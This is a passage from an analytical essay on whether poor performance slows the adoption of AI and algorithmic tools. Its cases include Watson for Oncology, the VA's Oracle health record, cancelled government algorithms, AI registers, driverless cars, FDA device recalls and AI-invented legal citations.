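Poor performance probably had a lot to do with this. Once the publicity has worn off, a hospital has little reason to renew a contract for software that its oncologists can't use for most of their patients. STAT's 2017 investigation had already found that relatively few hospitals had signed up, and IBM's own doctors thought the product very limited. But Watson Health had other problems. In 2018 it cut back a different part of its hospital business, which sold tools for managing contracts that pay hospitals by results, and blamed weak demand and changes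 to health insurance law. In 2020 IBM got a new chief executive, who focused the company on cloud computing. A better cancer product might have survived all this.

Sales ended three or four years after Norden's slides, and about eight or nine years after the original deal. Watson's modest sales and eventual withdrawal give the assumption some support, since a tool that worked would surely have sold better. But hospitals were using it for cancer care, about as high-stakes a task as medicine has, well before it was fit for the purpose.

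### The VA chooses the Pentagon's system

The VA's old health record, VistA, is more than 30 years old, is expensive to maintain and doesn't exchange records well with other hospitals. Since 2001 the department has abandoned three projects to modernise it because of poor planning, high costs or missing features. This history comes from congressional testimony by Carol Harris of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress (Harris (2026), in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*).

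In June 2017 the secretary of veterans affairs announced a fourth attempt. The VA would buy the commercial system that the Department of Defense was installing, so that one record could follow people from military service into veterans' care. Cerner, which made the system, signed a contract worth up to $10 billion in May 2018. The Department of Defense had begun using the system only in 2017, at four sites, so it had little experience to share. But many civilian hospitals already used Cerner's software, and a single record for soldiers and veterans was a sensible goal. The federal payments that pushed other hospitals to buy electronic records (HITECH) played no part in the decision.

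In November 2026 the current secretary, Doug Collins, said the VA had also known when it bought the system that the product didn't fully meet federal accessibility law (Will (2026), in *VA secretary*). The law should have prevented the purchase.

A health record mostly stores information, but it also transmits doctors' orders, displays drug warnings and lists patients who need another appointment. Errors in those functions can harm patients, just as a bad recommendation can.

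### Harm to patients, then a pause

A medical centre in Spokane, Washington, was the first to switch, in October 2020. A strategic review in 2021 led the department to delay further sites while it dealt with the problems in Spokane. It then added four more, in Washington, Ohio and Oregon, between March and June 2022.

The VA's inspector general reported the most serious fault in July 2022. When the system couldn't match a doctor's order, such as a referral to a specialist, to a valid location, it sent the order to a queue that staff in Spokane didn't know existed. More than 11,000 orders ended up there. A VA safety team judged that this had harmed 149 patients, including a homeless man at risk of suicide whose follow-up appointment staff never arranged. He later called a crisis line and needed hospital treatment. The inspectors said Cerner hadn't told the department about the queue. In 2024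 they reported that a scheduling error at the Columbus, Ohio, centre had contributed to a patient's death. The patient had missed a mental health appointment, and the software hadn't prompted staff to rebook it.

Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022, weeks before the inspectors' first report. In July the VA postponed new sites until January 2023. Later in 2022 it postponed them again, until June 2023, after finding slow performance and faults in scheduling, referrals and medication orders. An association of VA doctors and dentists welcomed the delay and called the system unreliable and prone to outages (NAVAPD's *VA Delays Deployment of the new Electronic Health Record*).

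In March 2023 VA officials confirmed that the record was linked to six cases of "catastrophic harm", including the deaths of four veterans, according to Digital Health Insights. The next month the department stopped introducing the record at new sites, except for a centre near Chicago that it runs jointly with the Department of Defense. Neil Evans, who was leading the project, said the department had been trying to fix the plane while flying it. GAO reported in May 2023 that only about 6% of users agreed that the system let them give good care.

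The three-year pause is the clearest example among the tools described so far of poor performance slowing a deployment. Clinicians, inspectors and lawmakers all raised safety objections, and the department cited them when it stopped. But the pause started two and a half years after the first site opened, and the five original sites kept using the system throughout.

### What the VA had fixed by the restart

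In December 2024 the VA announced that it would restart the rollout at four medical centres in Michigan. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to accelerate Oracle EHR rollout* reports that the VA added nine more in March 2025 and that an outage on 4 March froze the record at all six medical centres already using it and at 26 community clinics. The Michigan centres switched to the new record in April 2026.

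By then the department and Oracle had made more than 1,500 changes to the system, according to GAO's *Electronic Health Record Modernization*. They had also agreed on more than 1,000 standard procedures for all sites, a lawmaker told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. Collins later credited this standardisation with making the new sites easier to open. Harris confirms that the department had opened several sites with no serious test failures unresolved, which hadn't been true at the start. It had also set targets for all nine measures it uses to track the system. Seema Verma, who runs Oracle's health business, told Congress that the company had improved the pharmacy, referral and ordering functions and that the system was stable enough to expand (Verma 2025).

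It is harder to say whether the system was now safe, because nobody independent had checked. In 2023 GAO had advised the VA to commission an outside assessment of how well the record works for its users in live hospitals. By August 2026 the department had no plans to do so, and Harris warned that this raised the risk of deploying the system too early and endangering patients. The department had only partly carried out GAO's advice to set targets for user satisfaction and to resolve problems reported by staff on time. It hadn't shown that the data it moved from the old system were accurate enough.

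Staff were also still reporting dangerous errors. In December 2025, four months before the restart, employees told *The Washington Post* about disappearing notes, wrong medication doses, missed alerts and living patients whom the system listed as dead, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA staff cite Oracle Health EHR glitches as expansion nears*. These individual accounts don't show how often such errors happened or whether the old system made fewer. That same month, three senators wrote to Collins that staff were struggling to learn the system and reach its helpline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Senators raise concerns over VA Oracle Health EHR rollout*.

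GAO had made 18 recommendations about the project since 2020. According to the California American Legion, the VA had fully carried out two of them by late 2025. It had fully carried out four by August 2026 and seven by November, so it opened most of the new sites with at least 14 outstanding. Many of the 18 concern budgets, schedules and training rather than safety faults, but GAO asked the VA to address several of them, including user satisfaction, before it opened more sites.

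### Thirteen sites in six months

In its latest account to the Senate, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization* (18 November 2026), GAO reported that the VA had started using the new record at all 13 sites planned for 2026 within six months. The first six sites had taken from October 2020 to March 2024. The VA plans to add 26 more in 2027, the first four in January, and wants to reach all 170 medical centres by November 2031. That would leave about 125 for the last four years, or more than 30 a year.

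VA officials told GAO that the four Michigan centres were generally meeting their targets, which they took to mean that the centres could serve veterans about as well as before the switch. EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) reports that GAO hadn't checked whether the measures were valid or the data reliable, and that the department hadn't finished its survey of users. The early signs are better than those from 2020 to 2022, but they come from the VA, which wants to speed up the rollout.

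The VA physicians' and dentists' association was not persuaded. In early November it called for a pause until independent reviewers had examined patient safety and the department had fixed the problems at the sites already using the system (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause*). A former Oracle employee also alleged that the company had laid her off for warning supervisors that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could put veterans at risk (Oliverio, 2026, *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*). Her allegation is part of a dispute with an employer, but it concerns some of the same weaknesses that GAO has listed for years.

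The department has dismissed its critics. Collins said that the last two sites of the year, in Anchorage and Cleveland, "had no problems at all". His deputy, Paul Lawrence, called people with concerns about the rollout "luddites" and said that the old system couldn't do what veterans would need in future. *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) reports both remarks. Neither man answered the association's request for an independent review.

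### A ceiling of $27 billion

Congress has lately been angrier about money than about safety. In August 2026 the VA raised the limit on Oracle's contract from $10 billion to $27 billion, and many lawmakers learned of it only afterwards. The department said in contract documents that unexpected complexity and changes for individual sites had used up the old limit sooner than planned. According to *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026), Mike Sicilia, now Oracle's co-chief executive, told senators in 2022 that Oracle would absorb the cost of fixing performance problems above the original limit. In November he told them that the project's size and scope had changed. The number of connections to other systems, for example, had grown from 57 to 190.

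The contract is only part of the cost, and estimates of the whole vary.

| Estimate | Installing it | Running it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2022 | $32.7 billion | $17.1 billion (15 years) | $49.8 billion |
| Lawrence, September 2026 | About $37 billion | About $11 billion | About $48 billion |
| VA estimate that GAO presented, November 2026 | $37.2 billion | $19.3 billion (10 years) | $56.5 billion |

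Telecare Aware's *TTA's Fall Follies* (2026) breaks down the latest figure. Auditors still can't verify it because the VA hasn't shown them its calculations (Oliverio, *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B*, 2026).

### Why one ended and the other resumed

Watson for Oncology had many customers, and any of them could stop using it fairly easily because their oncologists still chose treatments themselves. The VA is a single buyer, and its hospitals can't work without a health record. "I don't have an option," Collins said in November. "This is what we use now." The department had committed $13.84 billion to the project by early 2025. That isn't in itself a reason to continue, but canceling would also have meant moving its live sites to another system, continuing to pay for VistA, and giving up a shared record with the Department of Defense. At least one member of Congress wants the VA to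 cancel the contract and hire Epic instead, but a fifth attempt would also take years. Under those conditions, even a sensible buyer may repair a bad product rather than replace it.

Watson's errors were also easier to see than the health record's. Oncologists who read Watson's advice already had their own view of the right treatment, so they could spot a bad suggestion and ignore it, which may be why no harm to patients came to light. A doctor in Spokane could not see when a referral had gone to the wrong queue.

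Poor performance slowed the adoption of both products. Watson never became a routine part of cancer care, and the VA, which originally planned to install its record over about a decade, now expects to finish in 2031 rather than around 2028. But neither product had to be shown to work before doctors used it on real cases, and the VA didn't have to show that its record worked before restarting installation. The department set its own measures, decided that the system met them, and chose the pace.

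Congress could still impose a condition of its own, because it controls the money. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, when the VA plans to open its next four sites. Donna Cusano, the editor of Telecare Aware, expects them to attack the project and thinks the rollout could stop in 2028 for political rather than operational reasons.

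## What collections of cancelled systems show

Watson for Oncology and the VA's health record are only two cases, but two groups of researchers have collected larger sets of decision tools that organisations dropped. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for tools that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in different countries and searched press reports and official documents, and had found 61 by September 2020.

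### Sixty-one cancelled government systems

| When officials stopped the system | Number |
|---|---|
| During development | 3 |
| After a pilot | 9 |
| After putting it to use | 31 |
| In advance, through a ban or moratorium | 18 |

On these figures, governments stopped about half the systems before using them, which Redden and colleagues take as a sign of care. But the 18 bans inflate that share. Many of them covered facial recognition in general, which differs from testing a tool and rejecting it, and some police forces may have tried the technology before the ban. Excluding the bans, officials stopped 31 of the remaining 43 systems (72%) after putting them to use.

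Doubts about whether the system did its job were a factor in 31 of the 61 cancellations, more than any other factor. Criticism or protest by civil society groups was a factor in 26, critical press coverage in 24 and legal action in 19. Redden and colleagues could record several factors for one system, and they recorded 147 across ten categories, an average of 2.4 per system.

The factors overlap because one often leads to another. A journalist may reveal that an agency is using a tool, campaigners take up the story, an auditor investigates, and the agency announces doubts about it. Redden and colleagues worked mostly from public documents and admit that these rarely establish causes. A court order clearly ends a system, but the influence of a newspaper article is much harder to judge. So the 31 cases are those where effectiveness came up, and some of those systems might have survived if nobody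 outside had complained.

Of the 31 systems that officials stopped after putting them to use, 17 faced critical press coverage and 18 faced a government review or legal challenge. At least four faced both. Outside pressure therefore played a part in at least 18 of these cancellations and possibly in all of them.

Legal action often had little to do with accuracy. In nine of the 19 cases, city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing. In the other ten, people or organisations went to court and won eight times, mostly because a system broke privacy law or denied people a fair process. A more accurate tool could have lost on the same grounds. Indiana was an exception, because its automated benefits system wrongly cut thousands of people off from food stamps and health insurance. The state then had a long court fight with its contractor over an agreement that still bound it.

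### Forty campaigns against algorithms

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) also covers companies. It examines 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, 16 of them outside the United States. The targets included chatbots, hiring software and rent-setting tools as well as government systems. Typically, outsiders discovered the tool or the harm it did, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who then had to decide what to do.

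Twenty-four of the 40 campaigns ended with the tool abandoned, mostly after it had gone live and mostly by the owner's choice. The researchers' public *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database* lists 15 endings as the owner's choice, but for five of those it also lists a court, an oversight body or a new policy. Few owners explained their decisions publicly, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders or finances sometimes mattered more than the reasons given.

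Getting a court or regulator to stop a tool generally took years when its owner resisted. The lawyers who challenged Idaho's disability-support formula spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement.

The count of 24 is broad because Johnson and colleagues treat a product as abandoned if at least one buyer dropped it. It includes PredPol, even though police forces elsewhere kept using it. Some owners repaired their tools instead of abandoning them, as Epic did with its sepsis model.

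### How long the endings took

The database gives the time between events only in broad bands, and not for every case. It has a usable time from release to first criticism for 30 systems, and from first criticism to abandonment for 18 systems that went live.

| Time taken | Release to first criticism | First criticism to abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Under a month | 6 | 7 |
| A month to a year | 10 | 2 |
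| More than a year | 14 | 9 |

A system typically ran for most of a year before anyone publicly objected, and half of those that ended lasted more than a year after the first objection. The database has both the release year and the abandonment year for 19 systems, and the median gap is three years. Excluding the four chatbots, the median is four years.

Few systems took an intermediate time to end. Four of the seven that ended within a month of the first criticism were chatbots, whose users could see the offensive or dangerous replies and post screenshots of them. Another was the algorithm that set British school-leavers' exam grades in 2020, which officials withdrew a week after students got their results. In all nine slow endings, an organisation had used the tool on people who hadn't chosen it. Eight were public bodies and the ninth was the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which used facial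 recognition on its customers. Johnson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to awareness, since people may not know that an algorithm has judged them. They also found that a stand-alone product is easier to drop than one on which other work depends. When courts struck down the formulas that allocated home care, officials had to quickly find another way to allocate it.

The dates are rough. The database dates SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, from 2018 to 2021, while Redden and colleagues date it from 2014 to 2020. The median of three years is probably too short, because it leaves out systems that hadn't ended. Spanish police began using VioGén, which estimates the danger to victims of gender violence, in 2007 and were still using it at the end of 2023, although an outside audit had found that it underestimated the risk.

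### Robodebt, MIDAS and Oregon's screening tool

From 2016 to 2019 Australia used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to reclaim what it calculated were welfare overpayments. It sent out thousands of incorrect debt notices, and recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money. Government reviews, journalists and lawyers exposed the errors while the system was running, but it lasted nearly four years. In June 2021 a court approved a settlement of A$1.8 billion for the victims.

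Michigan's MIDAS system made automated fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and falsely flagged more than 20,000 people. According to Redden and colleagues, the state stopped under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. In 2017 its legislature required staff to assess fraud by hand. In both places the errors were bad enough to end the system, but the agencies had kept using it after they knew about problems with accuracy. The agencies bore a small share of the losses (s in the rule for one buyer) until courts and other authorities stepped in, and then their share rose sharply.

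Oregon's case was less clearly about accuracy. In 2018 its human services department began piloting a tool that helped staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that tools of this kind could worsen racial disparities, and US Senator Ron Wyden contacted the department with questions. Two weeks after the story, the department decided to stop using the tool. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose tool was the model for Oregon's, kept its own despite facing the same criticism for longer. Because the two agencies responded differently to much the same evidence, the evidence alone can't explain their decisions.

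The German state of Baden-Württemberg fits the assumption better. Its police began trying out PRECOBS, a predictive policing system, in 2015. The state took an independent review into account and decided not to adopt the system, but it did so only in 2019, after four years of trials.

The cases suggest that poor performance often ends a tool's use, but usually after deployment and with outside pressure. For the assumption to hold, poor performance would have to keep the tool from going live. A forecaster can reasonably expect a bad tool to run into trouble eventually, but that trouble doesn't delay its first use and may not deter the next buyer. Robodebt and MIDAS had both collapsed years before Britain's crackdown on child benefit fraud, which relied on data wrongly showing that families had emigrated. The National Audit Office reported on the crackdown in June 2026. According to the Morning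 Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact* (2026), 23,000 families wrongly lost their payments, and officials had dropped a check against payroll records.

### What the collections leave out

Like Raji and colleagues' list of failures, both collections leave out bad tools that nobody exposed, so they can't show what share of bad tools survive. Redden and colleagues relied on what experts remembered and journalists reported, and Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because there was enough public material to build a timeline.

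The collections don't show what share of ineffective systems officials catch. If the governments that Redden and colleagues covered had considered or used 50 systems that didn't work, the 31 cancellations involving doubts about effectiveness would mean that officials caught most of them. If there had been 3,100, officials would have caught one in a hundred.

The collections also miss most of the tools that buyers turned down, as Wang and colleagues' search does. Those tools would be evidence for the assumption that poor performance slows adoption. Redden and colleagues found only three systems that officials stopped during development, and there must have been many more. Amazon's program for screening job applications is a rare case that came to light. The company began work on it in 2014 and disbanded the team in 2017 because the program was biased against women. The database lists it as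 never deployed, and outsiders learned about it only after Amazon had given it up. Unpublicised decisions like this could be common, in which case poor performance holds back far more tools than either collection suggests.

### Registers of all systems

A register of every system would supply the missing total. To test the assumption, it would also need to include tools that organisations considered and rejected, and to record each tool's accuracy, the dates it was bought, launched and withdrawn, and why its owner stopped using it. Redden and colleagues recommended public registers in 2022, and several governments now have one.

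The United States has the most useful of these. Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence must list their uses of AI every year, and the 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, up from 2,133 the year before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired roughly 9% of them, or about 325. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines a retired use as one that the agency listed the year before and has since discontinued. If agencies followed that definition, they ended about 15% of the uses on the 2024 list within a year or so.

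The collections can't provide a rate like this, but this rate counts uses that ended for any reason. An agency may retire a tool because the project finished or something better came along. The form has no question about why a use ended or how accurate the tool was. Many of the listed uses had never gone into full operation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of those with a known status were still in pilots or earlier stages.

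Systems are also hard to follow from year to year because the federal inventories don't use consistent identifiers. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found a 2025 counterpart for 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024. The other 801 may have ended, or agencies may have renamed, merged or split them, so the researchers did not count them as discontinued.

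The gaps are worst for the riskiest tools. Agencies had until April 2026 to make "high-impact" uses meet minimum safeguards or stop them. This could have shown how many tools fail when someone checks, but agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. Das and colleagues found that 44 of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 were not classed as high-impact in 2025. For most of the 44, the agency gave no reason or a stock sentence. Brookings reports that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk.

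Other countries' registers are less informative about cancelled systems. Canada published its first register, covering 42 institutions, in November 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025), so there are no later editions to compare it with yet. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 systems in it and found that the entries describe what the software does but mostly omit how uncertain its output is and how staff use their own judgement with it. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that registers rarely collect information on risks, appeals or outside evaluation.

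The European Union's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems, but *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) points out that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public can't see. Policing and the courts account for 32 of the 61 cancellations that Redden and colleagues found, so the closed section covers much of the area where outsiders have most often got tools cancelled.

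## Fields where approval or liability can stop a tool: driverless cars, medical devices and law

Police forces and welfare agencies could deploy most of the cancelled systems without proving that they worked. The assumption that poor performance slows adoption should hold more often in fields where a tool must meet some condition before deployment, or where courts can make users pay for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is driverless cars, and the evidence for the assumption there is strong.

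### Driverless taxis in California

A company needs permits from two state agencies to run a driverless taxi service in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a person at the wheel, another for testing without one, and a third for offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. To get a DMV permit, the company states the conditions in which its cars can drive and certifies that it has tested them and is satisfied that they are safe. The DMV doesn't give the cars a driving test, but it can suspend a permit if it decides that the cars are unsafe or that the company has misled it.

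Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its permits this way. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

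The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, in part by not showing officials video of the dragging at first. Cruise disputed the claim about the video. Within days, it stopped its driverless service across the country. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand.

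The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash, whereas Robodebt ran for nearly four years. The DMV could act without a lawsuit or a newspaper investigation, and without proving that Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers. The case isn't a pure test of performance, though, because the DMV might have been more lenient if it had thought Cruise was being open. Requiring permits also didn't keep the cars off the road until they were ready, since Cruise was already carrying passengers before the crash.

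### Waymo's growth

Waymo needed the same permits in the same city and kept them. The two companies therefore come close to offering a comparison between a better and a worse product in one market, which isn't available for most famous AI failures.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. It has expanded one city at a time, usually testing with its own staff before admitting customers. Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet had reached 4,000 cars by October, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

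Waymo operates in California despite the state's strict permits. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, together more than half its fleet (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

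Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

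Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because an estimated 32% of those are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate of crashes with any injury would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

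Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and lists them so that other researchers can repeat the work. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are too rare to compare yet, since American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. The figures are strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they now operate, but much weaker evidence that they would be safer in snow or on country roads.

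In each new city, the company, the regulators and the public can count the crashes before the service grows, much as Iowa farmers first tried hybrid corn on small plots. Narayanan and Kapoor say adoption works this way. It has been slow. After 17 years of development, Waymo has 4,000 cars, while more than 280 million vehicles are registered in the United States. Safety is one reason. Another is that Waymo has to pay for the cars, and DiMauro reports that some of the $5 billion it borrowed in October will go towards the larger fleet.

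### Cars with a responsible driver

Driver-assistance systems have spread much further. Tesla's Autopilot, released in 2015, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and remains legally responsible. California's permits for autonomous cars don't apply to it. The federal government doesn't approve cars before sale either. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, none of which specifies how well a driver-assistance system must perform.

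Regulators can also act after a tool is in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the United States, about 500 times Waymo's present fleet, because Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla fixed the cars with a software update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a part.

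A human who corrects the software's mistakes could make an unreliable system safe enough. However, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence in 2024 that partial automation prevents crashes, and people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely needs correcting. The comparison with Waymo is imperfect, because driver assistance is also cheaper and comes with a car that people want anyway. Still, Tesla never had to show a regulator that Autopilot reduced crashes before selling it, and the main legal reason is that a human was still the driver.

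A manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver is responsible for the car. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in 2019 and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict. But the verdict came ten years after Autopilot went on sale.

### What the Food and Drug Administration asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, which generally means that its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease. Most AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device go through the De Novo route, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

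*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that radiology accounts for 78% of the cleared devices. The article argues that 510(k) clearance lets gaps in the evidence pass from one product to the next, because a new device is cleared by comparison with an older one that may never have had a rigorous clinical test either.

FDA clearance still requires more evidence than most police software ever had to provide. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Of these, 505 had a publicly reported study of clinical performance, 218 had none, and the information was missing for 180. A clinical performance study may show that software finds tumours on stored scans without showing that patients live longer. Computer-aided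 mammography passed federal review in 1998 and then made little difference to radiologists' accuracy.

### What recalls reveal

If weak evidence lets bad devices through, makers should have to recall untested devices more often. In Ren and colleagues' data, they did.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

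The gap shrinks after adjusting for other differences between the devices, such as whether the product includes hardware. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study (plausible range 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). The ranges overlap heavily, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

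*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link. It matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, year and specialty. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, which suggests the first hospitals to use a device often found faults the review had missed.

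The two studies drew on largely the same list of devices, so they don't confirm each other independently. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of performance. A recall can mean a software update rather than removal from the market, and a device that few people use or check may never be recalled. In Lee and colleagues' study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. These companies may rush products out, as the researchers suggest, but they may also have more customers to notice problems.

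The FDA's review therefore screens devices mainly for similarity to older products. About 94% of the devices had no recall, but nobody knows how many of those work well and how many have faults that no one has looked for.

### Software that doesn't count as a device

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the four-part test for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as a patient's record, must support or advise a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice.

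Whether a program needs clearance doesn't depend on its accuracy. One that looks for pneumonia on a chest X-ray needs clearance, but one that suggests pneumonia from the same patient's notes may be exempt. The exemption relies on the doctor to catch mistakes, just as the rules on driver assistance rely on the driver. This is a weak safeguard if doctors follow the software as readily as the nursing students did in the Ohio State experiment.

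The FDA relaxed its policy on clinical decision software on 6 January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now won't enforce its device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA didn't define "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Vendors will therefore make the first judgement about whether their own products qualify.

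Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had said that it went beyond the law and held back useful software. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the new documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency issued them without first asking for public comment, which is unusual for a change of this size. The next day it also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026). Software for patients and caregivers generally still counts as a device, according to the CITI Program, a training organisation.

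A tool's legal category largely decides whether a regulator checks its performance before sale, and a vendor can influence the category through design and marketing. But the category matters only if the regulator enforces it. The 2022 guidance listed a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, yet hundreds of hospitals kept using Epic's sepsis model without clearance. Clearance doesn't create demand either. Newer mammography software is cleared but mostly has no dedicated payment, and it has spread slowly.

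### Invented citations in court

Lawyers don't need a regulator's approval to use AI, but judges can punish them for its mistakes. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Other courts have since imposed larger fines. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama took three lawyers off a case over invented citations because the judge thought fines and embarrassment were not enough to deter people.

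Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had a little over 500 cases by November 2025, when he was finding two or three more a day. If that pace held, the total would have passed 1,000 by the middle of 2026. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose. A case is counted only if someone notices the invented material, so part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers learning to check.

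The penalties have not stopped lawyers' use of AI from growing. In the American Bar Association's technology survey, the share of lawyers who used AI rose from 11% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, after the New York fine made headlines around the world. Thomson Reuters found that the share of legal organisations using generative AI rose from 14% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. We don't know how fast use would have grown without the penalties.

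This result appears to count against the assumption, because invented citations meet its conditions unusually well. Anyone can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist, and the lawyer who cited it is penalized. But a lawyer can avoid the penalty by spending a few minutes checking each citation, and still save hours on the draft. In the rule for one buyer, liability raises s, the lawyer's share of the losses, close to 1, while checking brings the extra error rate, q, close to zero. Liability therefore gives lawyers a reason to rely less on the tool but little reason to stop using it. The bar association's ethics guidance of July 2024 likewise allows lawyers to use generative AI but makes them responsible for verifying its output.

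The argument works less well for mistakes that take longer to find. A chatbot may cite a real case but misstate what the court decided, and a lawyer has to read the decision to notice. When Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, the tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Both companies sell these tools to lawyers who know about the penalties.

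### A supplier that refuses

A tool's maker can also refuse to supply it for certain purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

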